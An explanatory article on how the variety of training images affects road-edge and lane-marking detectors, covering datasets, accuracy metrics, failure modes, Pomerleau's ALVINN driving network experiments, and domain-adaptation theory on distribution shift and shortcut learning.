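# How the variety of training images affects whether road-edge detectors work on new roads

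## What a road-boundary detector does and what varies at the edge of a road

A road-boundary detector is a computer-vision model that takes an image from a vehicle's camera and returns the position of the road's limits, the lane's limits, or both. Lane-keeping systems use this output to steer, and automated vehicles use it to plan a path and locate themselves on a map. Engineers train a neural network to find these limits instead of writing rules by hand. They adjust the network until its output matches the limits already traced on a set of images. Those images show only some of the roads and lighting conditions the vehicle will later encounter, and they come from one or a few cameras. The detector's accuracy on other roads, in other light, or with other cameras depends partly on what the training images included.

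### Road edge, lane marking and drivable area

The road edge is the physical limit of the surface meant for driving, such as a kerb, a grass verge, a guardrail, or a change from asphalt to gravel. A lane marking is a painted line that bounds a lane. It may run along the road edge, a metre inside it, or down the middle of the road. The drivable area is the region that the vehicle could safely occupy at a given moment. In their survey *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) warn against equating drivable area with road surface, since an obstacle or temporary roadworks can close part of the surface without moving the edge.

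An unpainted country road with a strip of gravel on each side and a ditch beyond has no lane markings, so a lane-marking detector should return nothing. The road edge runs where the asphalt meets the gravel. The drivable area extends onto the gravel, because a driver can put two wheels there to let a tractor pass, but it shrinks if somebody leaves a trailer there. The location of the edge is also partly a matter of convention. Zhao and colleagues list shoulders among the features that bound a road, and an annotator who considers the gravel a shoulder might trace the ditch instead. A model trained on one convention and scored on the other will appear to misplace the edge by the width of the gravel.

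Datasets differ in which of these they label. KITTI's *Road/Lane Detection Evaluation 2013* (2013), a small and widely used benchmark from Germany, has 579 images of urban roads. It scores the whole road area in all of them, but labels the vehicle's own lane only in the 191 images in the category of marked two-way streets. Most work since then has been on lane markings, and Zhao and colleagues judge the benchmarks for road edges and kerbs to be less standardised than those for lanes. Results about paint should be applied to physical edges with care, because paint is meant to be visible, while a kerb is a step in height that a laser scanner measures directly but a camera may record only as a thin change in brightness.

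### From labelled images to a line

*Spatial As Deep* (Pan, Shi and colleagues, 2017) describes the dataset now known as CULane. The team recorded more than 55 hours of driving in Beijing from six vehicles, took 133,235 frames from the video, and traced up to four lane markings in each frame by hand as smooth curves. When a car hid a marking or wear had erased it, the annotators still drew it, estimating its position from the surroundings.

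Physical edges are harder to trace in a photograph, particularly behind parked cars. Suleymanov, Gadd and colleagues (2021), in *The Oxford Road Boundaries Dataset*, therefore traced them in a three-dimensional laser scan and projected the lines into the camera images. The laser was mounted low on the car so that its pulses passed under parked vehicles. This method produced about 750 labelled images an hour. The labels include edges where the road and pavement are the same height, and about a third of all the labels mark edges hidden from the camera.

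Training then works by error correction. The network starts with arbitrary or borrowed internal weights, and for each part of the image it outputs a probability *p* that a line passes there. A loss function measures the disagreement with the label *y*, which is 1 where a line passes and 0 where none does. Suleymanov (2019), in *Route Boundary Inference with Vision and LiDAR*, an Oxford thesis, uses a standard form to decide whether a hidden road edge crosses a given cell of the image:

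$$L = -\,[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,]$$

When an edge is present, the loss is about 0.11 if the network gives it a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if the network gives it 0.1. The training program computes how the loss would change with each weight, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Pan and colleagues did this 60,000 times with 12 images at a time, or about eight passes through their 88,880 training images. Lines fill so few pixels that a network could keep its total error low by finding none, so they multiplied the loss on background pixels by 0.4.

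The loss depends only on how well the network's answers match the labels, not on which pixels the network uses to reach them. Grass beside the road can therefore work just as well as the edge itself if the two appear together in the training images.

Detectors commonly output either a pixel mask, which is an image-sized map marking every pixel that belongs to a line, or a curve in the image. The network may describe the curve as a set of points, as an offset from a preset line, or as the coefficients of an equation. *Breaking Down Monocular Ambiguity* (2025) groups lane detectors in a similar way. A planner, however, needs positions in metres. *Monocular Lane Detection Based on Deep Learning* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual conversion, in which software uses the camera's known position and angle to project each image point onto the ground, assuming the ground is flat.

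On a hill, assuming that the road is flat puts its edge in the wrong place. Suppose a camera 1.5 m above the road looks at an edge point 30 m ahead and 4 m to the side, where the road has risen by 0.3 m. The line of sight drops 1.2 m over that distance and would reach flat ground only at 37.5 m. The projection therefore puts the point 5 m to the side, a metre too far out, even though the detector found the right pixels.

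The third form avoids this separate step. The network combines images from one or more cameras and outputs lines in a bird's-eye-view map, a plan of the surroundings in metres. *HDMapNet* (2021), an early system of this type, treats road boundaries as a separate class from lane dividers and pedestrian crossings. This separation makes such maps one of the few sources of detection scores for physical road edges.

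### Three accuracy scores

F1 combines two kinds of error. Precision is the share of reported lines that are correct, and recall is the share of real lines that the detector reported. With TP for lines correctly found, FP for false lines and FN for missed lines,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\quad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\quad F1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

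A detector that finds 80 lines correctly, reports 20 false ones and misses 40 has a precision of 80/100 = 0.80, a recall of 80/120 = 0.67 and an F1 of 0.73.

An F1 of 0.9 means something different in each of the following three evaluations, because they use different rules for when a predicted line matches a labelled one. Pan and colleagues use intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the prediction and label share divided by the area that they cover together. Since a line has no area, they widen both lines to 30 pixels and accept a match above an IoU of 0.5, or 0.3 in a looser version. The IoU of two parallel lines *s* pixels apart is (30 − *s*)/(30 + *s*), so the stricter version requires them to be less than 10 pixels apart. In TuSimple, a highway dataset, 85% of a line's predicted points must lie within 20 pixels of the true ones, as He and colleagues explain. Suleymanov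 allows 4 pixels.

Bird's-eye-view maps use mAP, mean average precision. The evaluator first measures the gap between a predicted line *P* and a true line *G*, both reduced to points, by the Chamfer distance:

$$d(P,G)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\min_{g\in G}\lVert p-g\rVert+\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\min_{p\in P}\lVert g-p\rVert$$

The Chamfer distance is the average distance from each predicted point to the nearest true one, plus the same in the other direction. Zhao and colleagues give it as a sum; *HDMapNet* takes the mean of the two terms, which halves the number. A prediction counts as correct if the distance is under a threshold. The evaluator then ranks the predictions by the model's confidence, accepts progressively more of them from the top down, and records precision at each level of recall. The area under the resulting precision-recall curve is the average precision (AP). *MGMap*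 (2024) averages AP over thresholds of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 m, as most work does. *Learning to Generate Vectorized Maps at Intersections with Multiple Roadside Cameras* (2025) describes the last step, which is to take the mean over pedestrian crossings, lane dividers and road boundaries.

Road boundaries therefore account for only a third of mAP. If AP for road boundaries fell from 60 to 30 while the other two classes stayed at 60, mAP would drop only from 60 to 50. Thresholds also differ between papers. *HDMapNet* uses 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 m, while *StreamMapNet* (2023) uses looser thresholds of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 m when it maps 50 m ahead instead of 30 m. AP also doesn't account for how far an error is from the vehicle, which *Impact of Localization Errors on Label Quality for Online HD Map Construction* (2026) tries to address with a distance-aware measure. Two mAP values are safe to compare only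 when their range, thresholds and classes match.

### What changes near the edge

Lighting changes the contrast between the road and its surroundings. Suleymanov lists strong shadows, bright sun, oncoming headlights and darkness as conditions that can leave a camera with no usable image. Shadows also add lines to the image. Dyna-Vision's *Various types of roads*, a page on early German work in vision-guided driving, notes that trees and buildings beside a sunlit road make its boundaries very hard to recognise. It adds that the strength of a brightness change is then a poor guide to whether it marks the road boundary, and that smooth continuation along the road is a better one. Wet asphalt reflects the sky and may look brighter than the verge, and snow covers both the painted lines and the road edge.

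Markings vary in colour, width, dash pattern and wear, and many roads have none. Worn paint breaks a continuous stripe into fragments, and without paint the strongest line near the edge may be a tar seam or a wheel rut. Pan and colleagues' best network had an F1 of 90.6 on normal roads, 66.9 in shadow, 66.1 at night, 58.5 in dazzling light and 43.4 where no line was visible. Some of this loss comes from the images themselves, which contain less visual information, rather than from missing training images. Training and test frames came from the same body of recordings, so night roads were presumably in both.

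The surface and the type of edge determine what the boundary looks like. A kerb gives a thin, sharp line, often with its own shadow. Where asphalt meets grass, the colour changes, but where it meets gravel, sometimes only the texture changes. According to Dyna-Vision, the easiest case is a smooth, uniform surface with good contrast at its edge, while dirt roads have jagged edges that need a different filter, one that compares two broad strips and ignores a wide gap between them. That advice was for hand-designed filters, whereas a trained network learns its filters from its training images. If those images show only kerbs, training does little to favour the broad filter.

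Simple geometry gives the exact effect of camera position. Over flat ground, a level camera at height *h* with focal length *f* records a point at distance *d* ahead and *x* to the side at *fx/d* pixels from the centre line and *fh/d* pixels below the horizon. The ratio of the two, *x/h*, determines the slant of the road edge in the image. For a car camera at 1.5 m and an edge 3 m to the side, the ratio is 2. For a camera at 3 m in a lorry's cab, the same edge has a ratio of 1, as would an edge 1.5 m to the side of the car. A network trained on car images to estimate distance from slant would therefore put the lorry's road edge at half its true distance. A longer focal length also enlarges everything in the image, and a wide-angle lens bends straight edges into arcs, which is why Pan and colleagues removed the distortion from their images before using them.

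Several of these features change at once from one region to another. Zhao and colleagues list painting conventions, kerb forms, road textures and maintenance standards among the regional differences. Vegetation, building style and the side of the road people drive on also differ. None of these defines the edge, but they all affect how the area next to it looks in an image.

### How detectors fail

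The simplest failure is a missed edge. Suleymanov shows night images in which his network finds no road edges, which he attributes to training only on daytime samples. In another image, the network for visible edges missed an edge that was unobstructed but underexposed, and a second network, built to infer edges hidden behind traffic, detected it from context. The opposite error is a false edge, where the detector draws a line that doesn't match a real edge, such as along the rim of a shadow. Pan and colleagues' network produced 1,990 false lines at crossroads.

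A displaced edge is a real edge that the detector puts in the wrong position. Hills, changed cameras and a lack of context can all cause this. Suleymanov describes a case in which his network misjudged an edge hidden by an obstacle because little in the scene indicated where the edge ran. F1 counts a line shifted beyond the tolerance as both a miss and a false line. A detector that misses 10 of 100 lines and draws no false ones therefore has an F1 of 0.95, while one that shifts 10 lines beyond the tolerance has an F1 of 0.90. A shift within the tolerance doesn't lower F1, even if it matters for where the wheels go.

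The scores do not reveal a fourth failure, a confident answer that rests on the wrong feature. If a network places the edge by the grass beside it, its lines are correct on every road where grass begins at the edge, and its reported confidence is high. The fault shows only on roads where the grass begins somewhere else. One can test for it by changing one thing in an image and checking how the output changes, as Suleymanov did on a small scale. He suspected that his second network might have learned to draw a hidden edge across any parked car, so he cut a car out of one image and pasted it into others. Where the car covered an edge, the network filled in the covered part, even when a flat coloured patch replaced the car. Where the network had no reason to infer a hidden edge, the output did not change. A handful of edited images is weak evidence, but F1 scores do not provide evidence of this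 kind.

### Distribution shift, variety and volume

All these failures become more likely under distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Formally, the joint probability of images *x* and correct answers *y* differs between the two: $P_{\text{train}}(x,y) \neq P_{\text{use}}(x,y)$. The images may change, as at night, or the correct answer for a given image may change, as when the road's edge is labeled at the edge of the asphalt in one dataset and at the ditch in another.

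More images help only if they add variety. Variety is the range of places and conditions in a training set, where a condition is a single value such as night, worn paint or a high-mounted camera. Volume is the number of images. The Oxford dataset has 62,605 labelled samples from seven drives, but 22,775 of them come from one drive over a 10 km route, an average of one every 44 cm, so neighbouring samples show almost the same piece of kerb. CULane's frames are about a second and a half apart and cover urban, rural and highway scenes, but all of them were recorded in Beijing.

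Coverage is the degree to which the conditions a detector meets in use, and the combinations of those conditions, also occur in its training images. Even if light, markings, surface, camera and place take only three values each, there are 243 combinations. A training set with many images of night scenes and gravel verges may have none of a gravel verge at night.

A test won't reveal gaps in the training set if the test images have the same gaps. Suleymanov's camera-based detector reached an F1 of 94.8 on visible road edges in 1,000 test images. These came from a drive that he had kept out of training, but it followed the same Oxford streets as the training images.

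## An early documented case: the ALVINN driving network

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) was a small network that steered a van from camera images. Dean Pomerleau developed it at Carnegie Mellon University from about 1989 to 1993. He usually trained each network for a few minutes on one short stretch of road, so the gaps in its training images are easy to identify. He also recorded what the van did when it encountered something missing from those images.

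The network returned a steering direction instead of the position of a road edge or lane marking. Pomerleau had to examine its internal weights to find out whether it steered by edges or markings, and he found that this depended on the road.

### From camera image to steering direction

*Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, Pomerleau's doctoral thesis (1992), describes the version of ALVINN that produced most of the results. Software shrank each camera image to 30 by 32 pixels. The 960 pixel values fed four hidden units, each of which responded to a weighted sum of the whole image. The hidden units fed 30 output units, which represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. The network had just under 4,000 connections. In training, the target output was a hump of activity centred on the driver's steering direction. On the road, the software fitted a hump of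 the same width to the outputs and steered towards its peak.

Before an image reached the network, the software reduced its red, green and blue values to a single number per pixel:

$$p=\frac{B}{255}+\frac{B}{R+G+B}$$

Asphalt is relatively strong in blue, while grass, dirt and yellow paint are weak in it, so the road usually appeared brighter than its surroundings in the processed image. A shadow lowers the first term, a pixel's blue brightness, but raises the second, blue's share of the pixel's total brightness, because shaded ground is lit by the blue sky. These effects nearly cancel. Pomerleau's processing therefore removed most shadows from the images, so the training set no longer had to cover them.

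The first version of ALVINN had 29 hidden units and an extra input from a laser rangefinder. Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 computer-drawn road images, after which it drove the van along a 400 m path through a wood at half a metre per second (*ALVINN*, 1989). Using drawn images also let him vary one property of the road and compare the resulting weights. When every road had the same width, the hidden units typically became templates for a whole road in one to three positions. When the widths varied, a typical hidden unit responded to one edge of the road, because a template of fixed width no longer fitted.

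Pomerleau considered it an advantage that "the data, not the programmer" determined which features mattered. In the same paper he warned that a network would drive poorly if its training examples didn't vary enough to cover the conditions it would meet. The drawn training images soon proved too limited. A network trained on drawn roads that curved less than the test road failed at a sharp bend, and a program that could draw convincing multi-lane or off-road scenes would have been prohibitively complex.

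### Adding variety to a four-minute drive

Pomerleau therefore turned to real images. A person drove the van while the camera supplied the inputs and the driver's steering supplied the correct answers. Pomerleau (1991) reported in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that training took under five minutes, but such a short drive leaves out a lot. A competent driver stays near the centre of the lane, so the images never show how to recover from a drift to one side. The images also come in long runs that are nearly identical. If the drive ended on a straight stretch of road, the network forgot how to handle bends and steered straight ahead. This kind of forgetting still affects lane detectors.

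One remedy was to have the driver swerve on purpose. Pomerleau rejected it because swerving in traffic is dangerous and because somebody would have had to switch learning off during each swerve away from the centre and on again during the return. Instead, he had the software make 14 altered copies of every camera image, each showing the road as it would look if the van were up to 0.6 m to either side and turned by up to 6 degrees. The calculation assumed flat ground.

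Each copy also needed its own correct answer. The software took the point the driver was heading for, a distance *l* ahead, and worked out the arc that would bring the displaced van to the same point. If the van would miss that point by a sideways distance *d* when driving straight on, the radius of the arc is

$$r=\frac{l^2+d^2}{2d}$$

If the driver was going straight, the target was 10 m ahead, and the copy showed the van 0.6 m off centre, the correct steering for that copy was a turn with a radius of about 84 m. The software discarded any copy that called for a sharper turn than the network could output, and the sharpest it could output usually had a radius of 30 m.

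Shifting an image leaves a blank wedge along one side, where the camera recorded nothing. At first the software filled each blank pixel from the nearest visible point on the ground, which smeared the painted line at the edge of the lane sideways. The length of the smear and the correct steering direction both depended on how far the software had shifted the image, so the network learned to steer by the smear. It drove badly on the road, where images contain no smears. Pomerleau then filled the blank pixels along lines parallel to the van's heading, which continued the painted line naturally. He trained one network with each method on the same drive and tested both on 100 other images of two-lane roads. The average steering error was 3.5 output units with the first method and 2.2 with the second.

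To deal with near-duplicates, Pomerleau kept a buffer of 200 examples and trained on all of them in every round. When 15 new examples arrived, he had to choose which old ones to discard. If he discarded the oldest, images from a long right-hand bend could fill the whole buffer. Discarding those with the smallest error kept the difficult images, but it also kept any example in which the driver had steered badly, until the network learned to copy the mistake. He settled on discarding the examples whose removal would bring the buffer's average steering direction closest to straight ahead. Training a network took about 100 rounds of about 2.5 seconds each, or roughly four minutes in total, and used about 100 separate camera images.

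### The bike-path experiment

Pomerleau tested the copies and the buffer on a paved bicycle path. He trained three networks on a 150 m stretch that ended in a long right-hand bend, then let each drive the van at 4 mph over a different 100 m stretch with a straight and bends in both directions. All three processed the same number of images in training, so only the mix differed. To measure accuracy, he marked the centre of the path every metre in paint too faint to appear in the networks' input. The van dripped water from a tube at its rear axle, and he measured the distance between the trail and the marks.

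| Training images | Average position | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images only | Drove off the right side of the path | – |
| Camera images and altered copies | 28.9 cm right of centre | 62.7 cm |
| Camera images, altered copies and buffer | 2.7 cm right of centre | 14.8 cm |

The network trained on camera images alone had overfitted to the final bend and kept turning right. With the altered copies added, the van reached the end of the stretch but did not stay on the asphalt throughout. The path was on average 2.9 m wide and the van 2.55 m, which left about 17 cm on each side, far less than the 62.7 cm standard deviation. Adding the buffer removed most of the bias to the right and most of the wandering. The standard deviation fell by about three quarters, to 14.8 cm. Pomerleau reported the ratio of the two standard deviations as a 423% improvement in accuracy.

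The experiment is good evidence that variety can matter when the number of images is held constant, though it compared only one network of each kind on one short stretch. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar roads, because the training and test stretches were on the same path. Results varied even on that path. In another test with the same training method, the standard deviation was only 7.2 cm, compared with 5.5 cm for the human driver. Pomerleau attributed the better result to fewer fallen leaves on the path.

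He also trained a network on a stretch of road with straights and right-hand bends but no left-hand ones, without adding altered copies of the images, and then calculated its response to roads at many positions and angles. The network strongly suppressed the correct output on roads that required a left turn. Another network, trained only on straights, failed on sharp turns in both directions. Neither fault was easy to see in a diagram of the weights.

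### Changes in weather and light

An ALVINN network trained on the bicycle path in sun, cloud or rain could drive there in either of the other two conditions. But networks trained without snow could not drive in it, and networks trained in snow could not drive after it had gone. In the processed image, the road was brighter than its surroundings without snow and darker with snow beside it. Pomerleau trained a single network to handle both conditions by combining images from each, so the failure came from missing training images rather than a limit of the network. He suggested that inverting the brightness of some images might have the same effect as collecting images in snow.

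For night driving, he instead switched to a laser scanner. The scanner supplies its own light, so its images of reflected brightness look the same day and night. A network trained on these images in daylight drove the path in complete darkness at 6 mph, with or without headlights. As with shadows, the training set did not have to cover darkness because it no longer affected the images.

### The ditch

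The altered copies changed the van's position and angle relative to the road, and the buffer balanced left and right turns, but neither changed what lay beside the road. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1990), Pomerleau reports that the network easily learned to drive in one direction on a dirt road with a distinct ditch on its right side. When he sent the van back the other way, it swerved from one side of the road to the other.

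The hidden units showed that the network had formed only weak detectors for the road itself, because the dirt road barely stood out from the ground around it, and that it relied heavily on the position of the ditch. On the return journey the ditch was on the left instead, and the weak road detectors kept the van on the road, but unsteadily. On the bicycle path, by contrast, a network trained in one direction could also drive in the other.

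ALVINN could drive on some roads only because it used whatever feature correlated with the correct steering. On a track with grass down the middle, it learned to follow the two wheel ruts. Where a road beside a railway was too poorly defined to follow, Pomerleau turned the camera towards the rails, and the network steered by them. A roadside ditch was as useful a guide as the rails, as long as it stayed on the same side of the road.

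### The bridge

The best-known ALVINN failure happened on a bridge. According to a 2016 *Nature* article, a network that had learned to use grassy roadsides as its guide went wrong where the grass stopped. That account rests on Pomerleau's recollection some 25 years later, but his February 1992 thesis contains a written record from the time.

Pomerleau had trained the network on two miles of a four-lane divided highway. The images showed painted lines on both sides of the lane and, in the upper left corner, a dark triangle of grass from the central reservation. The further left the van was, the larger the triangle appeared and the more the van needed to steer right, so the triangle's size reliably indicated the correct steering along the whole training stretch. The shifted copies moved the grass together with the road, so they only added more examples of the same link.

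The trained network drove the van for about four miles, swerving slightly towards or away from passing vehicles depending on how bright they were against the background. At a bridge where a concrete barrier replaced the grass, the van swerved so sharply that the safety driver had to take over. Pomerleau thought even the four miles were somewhat lucky, because that stretch had no guardrails and little traffic.

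Other evidence besides the swerve supports his explanation. The network's weights were large in the upper corners of the image, and it made little use of the centre and bottom. He also tested it on 180 images from a similar road, 32 of which had a guardrail on the left. On those 32, the average steering error was more than double the average for the whole set. The lane markings were still visible in these images and were a better guide, but the network gave them little weight.

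### Noise that helped and noise that did not

Adding random noise to every pixel is a common way to vary training images so that a network does not rely on their incidental features. When Pomerleau tried this, steering became worse across the test set, especially on the guardrail images. The noise hid the thin painted lines but left the large patch of grass visible, so the network depended on the grass even more.

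He then added what he called structured noise, which imitated objects that appear beside a road. In three out of four presentations of a training image, the software changed one region, usually near an upper corner. It might change the brightness of the grass, as if a barrier had replaced it, or add a uniform patch roughly the shape of a passing car. It left the image unaltered the rest of the time so that the network would still handle ordinary scenes.

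After this training, the weights in the upper corners were small, and the network relied mainly on the line marking the left side of the lane. Its error on guardrail images was about the same as on the whole test set, although the original training images were the same as before. This is the strongest evidence that the grass had caused the trouble, because changing the periphery of the images removed the fault. On its best highway run, the new network crossed the bridge and drove 21.2 miles before the safety driver had to intervene. That run ended when the width of the road changed significantly, which the structured noise did not imitate. The comparison with four miles is less exact, since two other runs were only slightly over 10 miles.

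Pomerleau doubted that a longer training drive would have worked as well, because bridges are rare. Suppose using the grass lowers the steering error by 0.1 units on each of 99 ordinary images and raises it by 5 units on one bridge image. The total error still falls by 4.9 units, so training teaches the network to use the grass even though the bridge is in the training set. Giving more weight to images with large errors would counter this, but it would also teach the network the driver's mistakes, and the training drive would still have to include every kind of rare feature at least once. Structured noise avoids both problems if the designer can predict what will change. Pomerleau acknowledged that his version assumed problems would appear at the sides of the image, whereas a car directly ahead hides features in the centre.

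### One network or several

Pomerleau concluded from the dirt road case that a network must be trained on a wide enough variety of situations to keep it from depending on temporary features. In the paper's next paragraph, he wrote that separate networks for different kinds of road, such as one-lane and two-lane roads, were more efficient than a single network for all of them. These conclusions are in tension because a specialised network's speed and accuracy come from its narrow training set.

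In his thesis, Pomerleau distinguished two cases. A guardrail or a passing car changes part of the image but leaves enough of the usual features to steer by, so a single network should learn to ignore it. One-lane and two-lane roads differ in all the relevant features, and he thought a second network worthwhile. The snow experiment suggests that his reason was largely training time. One network could learn both conditions, but it took longer, and he wanted a system that a driver could train in minutes on the computers in the van. Training time matters less for a detector that engineers train once, in advance, on tens of thousands of images.

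A system with separate networks also needs a way to choose between them. One method used a map that recorded which kind of road the van was on, but it required detailed knowledge of the area. Pomerleau therefore developed two ways to estimate a network's reliability. Output Appearance Reliability Estimation used the form of the steering output. *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* (Pomerleau, 1992) describes the other, which tests how accurately the original image can be rebuilt from the activity of the hidden units. A few hidden units cannot encode every detail of an image, so they come to encode the features that were frequent and consistent in training. An unfamiliar road, such as one with a different number of lanes, contains features they cannot encode, so the reconstruction is poor. Pomerleau found that reconstruction quality was a good estimate of how reliably a network would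 steer, and he used it to select among networks trained for different situations.

This method could plausibly have given a warning at the bridge, where a barrier stood in place of the grass. It would be less likely to detect a problem on a road where the grass looked normal but lay at a different distance from the lane, because the network could reconstruct that image well and still steer to the wrong place.

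## Why missing conditions cause errors: the theory

ALVINN swerved at the bridge because its training images had never shown a roadside without grass. Learning theory covers the general case, where a model's inputs come from a different distribution than its training examples. It explains why a missing condition is a different problem from a rare one, and why more images of familiar roads don't make up for a missing condition. The experiments behind this theory used image classifiers for digits, X-rays, photographs and toy vehicles. None of them measured detection of road edges or lane markings, so they are evidence for the mechanism but not for the size of the effect on roads.

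### Covariate shift and importance weighting

Covariate shift is a relatively mild form of distribution shift. The mix of images changes, but the correct answer for any given image stays the same. With *S* for the source, where the training images come from, and *T* for the target, where the detector is used,

$$p_S(x)\neq p_T(x),\qquad p_S(y\mid x)=p_T(y\mid x)$$

A detector trained mostly on daytime images but used equally often by day and at night is subject to covariate shift. Differing labelling conventions cause another kind of shift, because the same image then has two correct labels.

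The usual correction is importance weighting, which *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) credits to a paper by Shimodaira from 2000. It multiplies the loss *L* on each training image by the weight $w(x)=p_T(x)/p_S(x)$. The average over the source then equals the average over the target, because $p_S$ cancels:

$$\sum_x p_S(x)\,\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}\,L(x)=\sum_x p_T(x)\,L(x)$$

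Suppose 90% of the training images show day and 10% show night, while the vehicle spends half its driving time in each. Day images get a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and night images a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. If the detector is wrong on 2% of day images and 20% of night images, its error on the training mix is 3.8%. The weighted error is 11%, which is the correct error rate for the vehicle's driving.

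If the training set has no night images, their weight is 0.5/0, which is undefined, and nothing cancels. Software wouldn't report this problem, because it computes weights only for the images it has. It would give each day image a weight of 0.5 and compute a weighted error of 1%. The true error is 1% plus half the error at night, so it could be anywhere from 1% to 51%, and the training images alone cannot narrow that range. *Stratified Learning* (2021) gives the formal condition that every input that can occur in the target must also be possible in the source. When source and target have nothing in common, *Nearest Neighbor-based Importance Weighting* (2021) notes that one generally can't learn anything about the target from the source without prior knowledge of a link between them.

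A very rare condition has a defined weight, but the resulting estimate is unreliable. If 10 of 10,000 training images show night and each gets a weight of 500, those ten images make up half of the weighted total. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes a compromise that raises the weights to a power. A power of one half shrinks a weight of 500 to about 22. This makes the estimate steadier but corrects only part of the shift, and the best power depends on unknowns such as the severity of the shift and the noise in the data.

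Two photographs almost never match in every pixel, so nearly every new image is, strictly speaking, missing from the training set. "Missing" is useful only when it refers to properties that matter for the task, such as the light or the road surface. *Mandoline* (2021) identifies high-dimensional data and inputs missing from the source as two central difficulties for importance weighting. A detector trained only on cloudy afternoons may well work at dusk, even though the weight is undefined there, but the weighted training error gives no assurance that it will.

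### A bound on the error in a new setting

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a limit on target error that doesn't require covariate shift. It applies to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a road edge crosses a given cell of an image. For any model *h* from the set $\mathcal H$ of models that training could produce,

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(D_S,D_T)+\lambda$$

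The source error $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the share of wrong answers on new images from the source.

The divergence $d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$ measures how different the source and target images are for models of this type. Any two models in $\mathcal H$ disagree with each other at some rate on source images and at some rate on target images. The divergence is twice the largest difference between these two rates across all pairs of models. If two possible detectors disagree on 1% of cells by day and 40% at night, half the divergence between day and night is at least 0.39. A missing condition enters the bound through pairs like this one, because daytime images barely distinguish the two detectors and training on them could produce either.

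The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest total error that a single model can achieve across the source and target settings. It is small if one detector could do well on both. If source annotators mark the road edge at the asphalt and target annotators mark it at the ditch, no detector can match both sets of labels, and $\lambda$ is large even if the images look similar.

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the best joint model. The target error of *h* is at most the target error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which *h* and $h^*$ disagree on target images. By definition, that rate exceeds their disagreement rate on source images by at most half the divergence. Their disagreement rate on source images is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, where $\lambda$ is the sum of the source and target errors of $h^*$.

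Ben-David and colleagues also showed how to estimate a divergence of this kind without labels, by training a second classifier to distinguish source images from target images. If it misclassifies 5% of each, the estimate is 2 × (1 − 0.05 − 0.05) = 1.8. Half of that is 0.9, so a detector with a source error of 3% would have a bound of 93% even before adding $\lambda$. A network can easily distinguish night from day, or one camera's colour tint from another's. The divergence is then close to its maximum of 2, and the bound does not rule out a detector that is wrong every time. This is true even if the tint makes no difference to finding the edge, because the divergence depends on the worst pair of models rather than the one that training produced.

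Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, examined whether such bounds can give useful numbers. One obstacle is that estimating $\lambda$ requires target labels, which the engineer lacks. Another is that nobody can search all pairs of neural networks for the largest disagreement, and a partial search underestimates it. Estimating from a limited number of images also adds a term to the bound that is huge for large networks.

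They then computed four bounds that avoid some of these problems, on mixtures of handwritten digits and of chest X-rays. They deliberately made the tests easy, so covariate shift held, no condition was missing, and the largest weight was about 11. All four bounds still exceeded 1, meaning an error rate above 100%, until they used part of the training data to choose the starting assumptions about the network's parameters. Some of the bounds then became informative.

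In one of the four, the penalty for limited data is proportional to $\beta/m$, where $\beta$ is the largest importance weight and *m* is the number of training images. If the most underrepresented condition becomes ten times rarer in training, the engineer needs ten times as many images to keep $\beta/m$ unchanged. If the condition is absent, $\beta$ is infinite, so no number of images is enough.

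A few labelled images from the target can help. Ben-David and colleagues analysed training on a mixture that gives target error a weight of $\alpha$ and source error a weight of $1-\alpha$. The mixed error differs from the true target error by at most

$$(1-\alpha)\left(\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}+\lambda\right)$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.8, this gap is at most a fifth of what it would be with source images alone. But a small number of target images then dominates training, so their peculiarities matter more. In classifying the sentiment of text, intermediate values of $\alpha$ worked better than using only source data, only target data, or equal weights for every example.

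Another approach tries to reduce the divergence by training the network to extract features that look the same in both settings. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) warns that this may not be enough if no single model does well on both. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites evidence that the best joint error was much higher with features from one such method than with those from an ordinary pretrained network. Training a network to extract similar features from day and night images can also discard the faint contrast that marks a kerb.

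### Why training favours the grass

The bound limits how badly a detector can do, but it doesn't explain why training would produce the worse of two possible detectors. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue that many failures of deep learning come from shortcuts. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training images but not in general, like the grass ALVINN steered by.

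The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose a detector can find the physical road edge from two cues. The texture of the pavement gives the correct position in 90% of images everywhere. The grass gives it in 98% of images with a grass verge, but in only 50% of images without one. Let *f* be the share of training images that lack a verge. The training accuracy of the grass cue is

$$0.98(1-f)+0.50f=0.98-0.48f$$

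If the training procedure must choose one cue, it selects grass as long as grass is more than 90% accurate on the training images. This holds while *f*, the share of those images without a verge, is below 0.08/0.48, or one sixth. When 5% of the images lack a verge, grass is 95.6% accurate, so the procedure still selects it. On a new road without a verge, the detector is then right half the time, while the other cue would have made it right 90% of the time.

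Collecting more images in the same proportions makes the wrong choice more certain and doesn't change this threshold. At *f* = 15%, grass scores 90.8% on average, barely more than texture. If errors are independent, texture would score higher by chance about one time in four with 1,000 training images, and almost never with 100,000.

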